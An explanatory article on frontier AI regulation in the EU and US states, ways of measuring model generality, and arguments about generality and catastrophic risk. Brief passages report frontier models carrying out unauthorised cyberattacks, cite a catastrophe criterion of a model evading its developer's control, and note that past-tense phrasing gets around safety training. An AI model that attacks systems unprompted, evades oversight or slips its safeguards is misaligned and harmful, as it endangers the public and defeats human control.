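# Frontier AI Regulation and General-Purpose Models

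## What general-purpose models are and how frontier AI came to be regulated

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer never planned for. Since 2023, several governments have written laws for the companies that build the most capable of these models, called frontier models. The laws aim to prevent mass casualties or economic damage on a similar scale. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have such laws. The US federal government has none as of December 2026 and relies mainly on voluntary arrangements with developers.

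### Specialised and general-purpose models

For decades most commercial AI models did one job. A spam filter, for example, is trained on a large set of emails that people have marked as junk or legitimate. A training algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches those labels as often as possible. The finished filter takes in an email and outputs the probability that it is junk. It cannot translate or summarise the email, and a company that wanted a translator would have to train another model on other data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts spam filters and translation tools of this kind with foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computation to produce and which other companies can use to build many different applications. California's statute also uses the term "foundation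 model", while the EU calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model".

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can do many different tasks with one set of weights. It can draft a lease, find a bug in a program, explain a blood test or teach Portuguese, depending on what the user types. With access to other software, newer models can also run programs, search files and carry out tasks with many steps.

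The breadth comes largely from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers assemble trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The model receives a stretch of this text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The text covers subjects such as chemistry, law and programming, and the model's predictions of how a chemistry paper continues cannot keep improving unless its weights come to encode some chemistry. Getting better at predicting the rest of a half-finished sorting function likewise requires encoding some knowledge of programming. Because the text covers nearly every subject, training on this one objective gives the model some competence in nearly all of them.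 Developers do not specify each subject or skill the model will learn, and they discover many of its abilities by testing the finished product.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during post-training, and they also gain much of their skill at long tasks such as debugging.

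A model's ability also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses after training to answer or act. A user can increase it by letting the model reason longer, make more attempts or run as many copies in parallel. The model may then solve problems that it can't solve in a quick reply, even though its weights are the same. A statement about what a model can do is therefore incomplete without some account of how much inference compute it had.

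### Training compute and the frontier

Legislators wanted a property of models that they could count, and most chose training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for decimals. The similar term FLOPS means operations per second and measures speed. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months.

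*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) points out that "frontier" describes a position in a moving field. The term has no single definition. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, so a model stops qualifying as the field catches up. Under California's definition, a foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training exceeds the compute threshold, and it remains one regardless of its age.

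Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Newer models have since far surpassed all three. An Associated Press story, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), noted that two years earlier people knew AI best for research help and image generation. Frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

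### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the most exact definition. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Either figure is enough. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

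- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophe leaves out many harms. Ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion would probably not qualify, because no single incident reaches the threshold. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a human hacker directs the model step by step would not qualify either, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. The statute also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The duty to report covers less severe incidents, including a loss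 of control that injures one person, which counts as a "critical safety incident".

Other American legislators have converged on these figures. Earlier bills set the threshold at 100 deaths, SB 53 lowered it to 50, and New York and Illinois followed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk and has no casualty figure. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must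 also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. Large-scale manipulation counts, so a model that helped to mislead millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act without posing a catastrophic risk under California law. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, also covers harm on a smaller scale. CSIS notes that it has developers report even one person's death within ten days.

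### From the first executive order to the state laws

The vocabulary of frontier AI regulation dates largely from the summer of 2023, months after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. In July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors published a paper that defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition includes potential danger, while the Frontier Model Forum's is based mainly on performance. At the time, OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models.

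President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government when they trained models above a compute threshold and to share the results of their safety tests, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS finds that most of the state bills still use the order's main threshold as their reference point.

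The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It would have placed strict duties on AI in areas such as hiring or medical devices and few or none elsewhere. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they are not built for a particular use, so negotiators added a chapter on them before the Act was completed in June 2024. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

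In 2024 California's legislature passed a harsher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, which became *The California Report*.

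SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is much milder. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must summarise their assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

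New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Amendments in March 2026 aligned its scope with California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act lost a requirement for outside evaluation of models after fierce opposition. Illinois kept such a requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026.

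All three state laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. CSIS is less comfortable with these measures. The ones that won broad support are those the leading companies already practised, and the same few companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. Because these groups were already talking to each other, their agreement is weak evidence that the measures are adequate. CSIS calls the measures a lowest common denominator and cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale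 risks.

### The US federal position in late 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year but dropped it. In December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and proposed to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then began to consider government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up only a voluntary scheme.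 Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits for AI models.

Accounts differ on what developers volunteer for. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) says the government gets up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who also get it early, and that a draft in May allowed 90 days. The detailed testing framework has not settled the matter for outsiders, because the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.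 Officials had finalised it in August.

Although testing is voluntary, the federal government still has power over frontier AI. Ten days after the June order, federal officials used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

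A House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state law (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

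Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). AI is already an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates that the Senate was moving too slowly. He asked for a strong system of third-party evaluation and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that develop more capable successors with little or no human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan that includes compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Any resulting bill would still need Trump's signature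 or enough votes to override a veto.

The existing laws, and much of the argument in Washington, focus on general-purpose models. SB 53 would ordinarily exclude a specialised model for designing proteins, whatever it could design, but it covers a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and emails if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. A model's breadth of ability could strengthen or weaken the case for regulating it. One argument for focusing on general-purpose models is that a model that can do almost anything may be able to do many dangerous things, and nobody can list them all beforehand. An argument against is that harm comes from particular people using particular abilities, and most of what a general model does is innocuous.

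## How laws and researchers test whether a model is general

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 apply only to models that count as general. The EU looks mainly at how much computation went into training and the kind of output the model produces, while California's statute sets three short conditions, none of them numerical. Neither law requires anyone to measure how many things a model can do. Researchers have tried to measure general ability more directly, by comparing models' scores on dozens of tests.

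### The European test

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", is competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, so the law would still cover a broad language model sold only as a tool for reading contracts. Models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market.

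The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters (essentially, weights) and was trained on "a large amount of data", but it does not define "large". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this test because it thought it impossible to list every task that a general model should be able to do, and it wanted a test that small companies could apply easily.

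The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion". A model that meets it is treated as general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow set of things well. Developers of general-purpose models have the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright, and the heavier duties for systemic risk presumptively apply from 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Language gets special treatment because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

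The Commission favored compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. For a typical language model, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter is used in roughly six operations per token, two to produce the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

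In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, originally proposed a figure ten times lower, 10^22 FLOP, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It based the figure on four models with roughly a billion parameters, including two language models that had taken 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The final guidelines leave those two out. The Commission explains that non-commercial groups had trained such models purely for research, so they were not representative of what the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models on the new list are at or above 10^23 FLOP.

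This is a weak basis for a test of generality. Both lists give the models' sizes and training compute, but not what the models can do. The largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters, is the only one below the new figure, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, exceeds the figure because its developer trained it on 36 trillion. The threshold reflects how companies trained small commercial models in 2025, not the point at which models become general. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

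The guidelines' examples show how a developer can rebut the presumption. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because a transcript is text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, compose music from prompts and lyrics, or increase the resolution of images. The image example fits the final wording awkwardly, since an upscaler does not turn text into images. It is probably left over from the draft, which covered any model that could generate text or images.

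Models that forecast the weather or play chess or video games do not meet the criterion, however much compute their training takes, because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. No rebuttal is therefore needed, and their narrow range of tasks confirms that they are not general.

A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission says the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

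### California's three conditions

SB 53 covers only foundation models, no matter how much computation is used in training. The statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on "a broad data set", designed "for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

California's conditions concern the model's training data, its developer's intentions and how others could adapt it. The EU definition depends more on what the finished model can do. The difference could matter if a model turns out to be more general than its developer planned. European regulators could point to its abilities, whereas in California the developer could argue that it didn't design the model to be general. That argument would be hard to sustain for a chatbot that its developer advertises as able to help with almost anything.

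Both tests exclude the transcription model, which has one kind of output and one use. A model trained only on computer code is harder to classify. The AI Office's draft included one as an example and suggested that its developer could rebut the presumption, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit the example. Code counts as text, so such a model still meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and its developer would have to show that it is narrow. That would be difficult for a strong model, because programs can analyse data, run simulations and operate other software.

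Whether the code model qualifies under SB 53 would depend on what "broad" means. Its training data would be narrow in form, since all of it is code, but broad in subject, because people write programs for purposes as different as payroll and particle physics. The statute does not specify whether form or subject matters. Image generators are also hard to classify. The Commission accepts that generating images from text is flexible enough to count as general, but it is less clear that a model producing only images has the "generality of output" that California requires.

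California's wording has had little practical effect on such cases because models trained with less than 10^26 operations are outside the law anyway. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review covers the compute threshold but not the wording of the "foundation model" definition.

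### Placing models and tests on one scale

A regulator could instead test the models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. The AI Office considered benchmarks in April 2025 and found them "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open using them later.

One practical difficulty is that no benchmark works for long. Weak models score near zero on a hard test and strong models score near 100% on an easy one, so neither test can rank the whole field. Researchers also rarely run every model on every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to combine the incomplete results. Their method gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale and a slope α. It then predicts a model's score with this formula:

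predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The predicted score approaches 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes. A benchmark has a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the rest.

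This example combines Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for three real models with two invented tests. The easy test has a difficulty of 1.6 and a slope of 3, and the hard test has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score, easy test | Predicted score, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 50% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 65% | 6% |
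| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 96% | 65% |

Suppose a new model has taken only the easy test and scored 73%. Solving the formula for capability gives about 1.93, so the model should score about 9% on the hard test. Another model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, which gives it a capability of 2.5. The second model is more capable, although the two have never taken the same test. The comparison is possible because other models have taken both tests, and their scores show how much harder one is than the other.

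In practice nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A computer adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

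The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. One version of GPT-5 mini scores about 142 on the index. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

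On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts on average for 81% of the variation in scores. It does worse on some specialised tests. Anthropic's recent Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, but several scored lower on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

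The index cannot prove that models have one general ability, because its formula assumes this by giving each model a single value of C for all tests. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they assumed it to see how well the simplest version would work.

### How much one common factor explains

Principal component analysis is one way to check the assumption. It finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If every test separates strong models from weak ones in much the same way, this sum captures nearly all the variation. If ten tests are unrelated, it captures only about a tenth. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a "general intelligence" is common to all mental tests, and psychologists have studied human test scores in this way for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,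 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

*Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, was an influential early application to language models. They found that three components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, according to *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The components corresponded roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming. They rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so a few numbers could summarise how models improved with more compute.

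Later work with newer and more varied tests found a smaller common factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variation in scores. Every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight, so models good at one tended to be good at the others. The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. It separated models good at operating software over many steps from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which dominated the software end.

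Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank on a programming test is therefore a good guide to its rank on a reasoning test, and only a slightly better guide to its rank on another programming test.

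But some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the skills involved are unrelated, because developers have improved all of them. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. To try to remove the effect of release date, Krakauer subtracted from each score the value that the general trend predicted for that date. The first component still explained 77%, so a strong common factor remained among models of the same age.

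Krakauer also argues that the common factor weakened once developers began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, too few to support the conclusion. Krakauer also reports that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated once the common factor is removed, and reads this as a sign of growing specialisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the common factor from five tests with nearly equal weights forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 even if models do not specialise at all, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The positive correlations that remain, between the two hardest tests (mathematics and science) and between the tests of simple arithmetic and programming,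 are more informative.

The estimates range from half to 90% largely because the researchers chose different models and tests. A handful of similar academic tests will produce a larger common factor than a collection that includes video, computer games and office work. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, analyzed 591 models and put the figure at 66%. All of these studies find a substantial common factor, but none supports a precise figure for how general AI ability is.

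They also don't show why the factor exists. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, so that improving it makes them better at unrelated tasks. Or developers may be improving many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same either way. It treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and the models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests that skills are separate, though training on such data may improve other skills too. If most skills do need separate work, models will keep getting broader only while developers can afford that work.

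### Why a high average is not the same as breadth

A common factor describes how models differ, and it can be large even if every model is narrow. Ten algebra tests, for example, would produce a strong common factor. Skills that every model lacks don't affect the analysis, because if all models score zero there is no variation to explain. The result therefore depends on which tests researchers include, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

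A single score also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Commission's research service, as a possible way to identify the most capable general-purpose models. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used the first component to calculate the weights:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

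MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects, GPQA tests graduate-level science, MATH tests competition mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The researchers used GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold, with scores of 90% on HumanEval, 48% on MATH and 44% on GPQA. A model that scored only 30% on HumanEval would get the same total if it scored 95% on MATH and 47% on GPQA and matched GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. It would count as equally capable under the formula despite being far worse at programming.

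The same trial showed how easily a score can be wrong. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest open models at the time, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The researchers noted this fault and presented the trial as a proof of concept. Less obvious errors are also common. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that average scores contain substantial measurement noise.

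Epoch AI warns that specialised models may receive low scores on a general index despite being very capable in their own field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index uses many tests that the general index does not include. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, for example, is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160 but weaker in other areas.

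In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that accounts for breadth. Their study, also for the Commission's research service, selects four of 14 mental abilities: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question gets a rating for how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, excluding questions that demand more of another ability.

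The method of averaging these levels matters for uneven models. A model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 4, the same as a model with 4 in every ability. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, is 2.5 for the uneven model and 4 for the even one. A regulator could also require a minimum level in each ability, or in three of the four. Burden and colleagues found that the choice of average made little difference for the language models they tested, because those models were fairly even across the four abilities. They were even partly because the four abilities chosen can all be tested with text, while the ten left out included navigation and physical interaction.

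The choice of pass mark had more effect. Burden and colleagues suggest that a level of about 4 matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, citing GPT-4o as an example. But their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, just below the mark, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gets 3.73. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 passes with 4.13. Llama meets the Commission's compute criterion, since a model with 405 billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 41 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of an ordinary training set. It fails here while the smaller model passes because reaching the minimum average level takes skill at hard questions. A model can answer a wide range of easier questions competently and still fail, even though Article 3(63) requires competence across many tasks, not excellence in any of them.

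## Why generality is said to raise catastrophic risk

Supporters of laws that cover only general models argue that breadth adds risk because general training produces dangerous abilities that developers did not intend, and because nobody can list a general model's uses in advance. They also worry that one faulty model may be built into thousands of products, that a broad model can carry out long plans by itself, and that only a broad model could automate AI research.

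A general model can be dangerous for reasons other than its generality, so the evidence for these arguments is easy to misread. One way to tell is to ask whether a specialised model with the same dangerous ability and no others would pose the same risk.

Specialised models can sometimes be dangerous too. Researchers once took a drug-discovery model whose objective penalised toxicity and changed the objective to reward it. Within hours, the model had listed tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Someone would still have to make and release the chemicals, but that would also be true if a chatbot had produced the list.

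Definitions can obscure the distinction between general-purpose and specialised models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts the biology models AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. The European Commission's criterion would probably exclude both, since they generate neither language nor pictures from text. The report also says that a biological model designed a heavily modified virus, though one that infects bacteria, not people. This danger comes from a kind of model that the EU would probably call specialised. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent singled out specialised biology models as a potentially massive risk.

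### The three problems of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating frontier models as a class. Its "unexpected capabilities problem" is that a model may acquire dangerous abilities without its developer noticing. The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release. The "proliferation problem" is that dangerous models can spread to criminals and hostile governments through open release, theft or imitation. Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it doesn't know about, and it may publish the model's weights before anyone discovers the danger.

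This was largely a forecast, as Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 could yet do severe harm.

The deployment problem has proved real. Bengio and colleagues note that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. They also cite a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release, but only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest abilities in that field, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

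Generality makes misuse harder to prevent because one model combines many abilities. A company can offer a toxin-design model only to a few vetted laboratories, and the public loses little. It can't do that with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work, so it has to withhold the dangerous abilities while selling the rest. But the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, and the developer can't know in advance which use someone will want. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is helpful in a company's internal messages and harmful in propaganda.

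Dangerous abilities have also spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and now costs hundreds of millions, but running a finished model is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues observed that rivals commonly matched a new result within one or two years, but in 2026 it took much less time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that by June, two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*).

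Specialised models spread in the same way as general ones. Anderljung and colleagues' examples of proliferation include StyleGAN, which generates pictures of faces, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Outsiders reproduced AlphaFold 2 within about two years. Generality adds to the risk mainly because more people have a harmless reason to copy a general model, and the copy includes its dangerous abilities.

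Anderljung and colleagues excluded specialised models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI. They reasoned that someone who builds a model to maximise the toxicity of chemicals intends the harm, or at least foresees it, and is therefore easier to hold legally liable. This reasoning only partly fits the drug-discovery model, which was built for medicine but generated toxic molecules after a small change to its objective.

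### Abilities that nobody aimed for

The premises of the argument about by-products are that broad training gives a model abilities its developer did not intend, that some of these abilities are dangerous, and that the developer cannot remove the dangerous ones without damaging useful ones.

Virology provides some support. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is less clear how much help a novice would get. In one trial, models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier trials, most of them small, found little or no effect.

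Hacking is a stronger case. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which attributes the model's skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when the institute gave it access and directed it to attack.

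In further tests, Mythos became the first model to complete the second of the institute's two simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The tests also showed that hacking ability can improve within a single version of a model. A developer that tests only at launch could miss such gains.

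The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that the hacking ability was a by-product. Beren suspects it came mainly from reinforcement learning aimed at hacking rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger pretraining run. If so, a developer could avoid much of the danger by not training models to hack. GPT-5.5's similar scores fit either explanation, since hacking skill may follow from general progress in programming, or both companies may have trained for it.

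The latest evidence, on cryptography, leaves the same question open. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and recover its keys within hours.

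In a more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat, and that the new American "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

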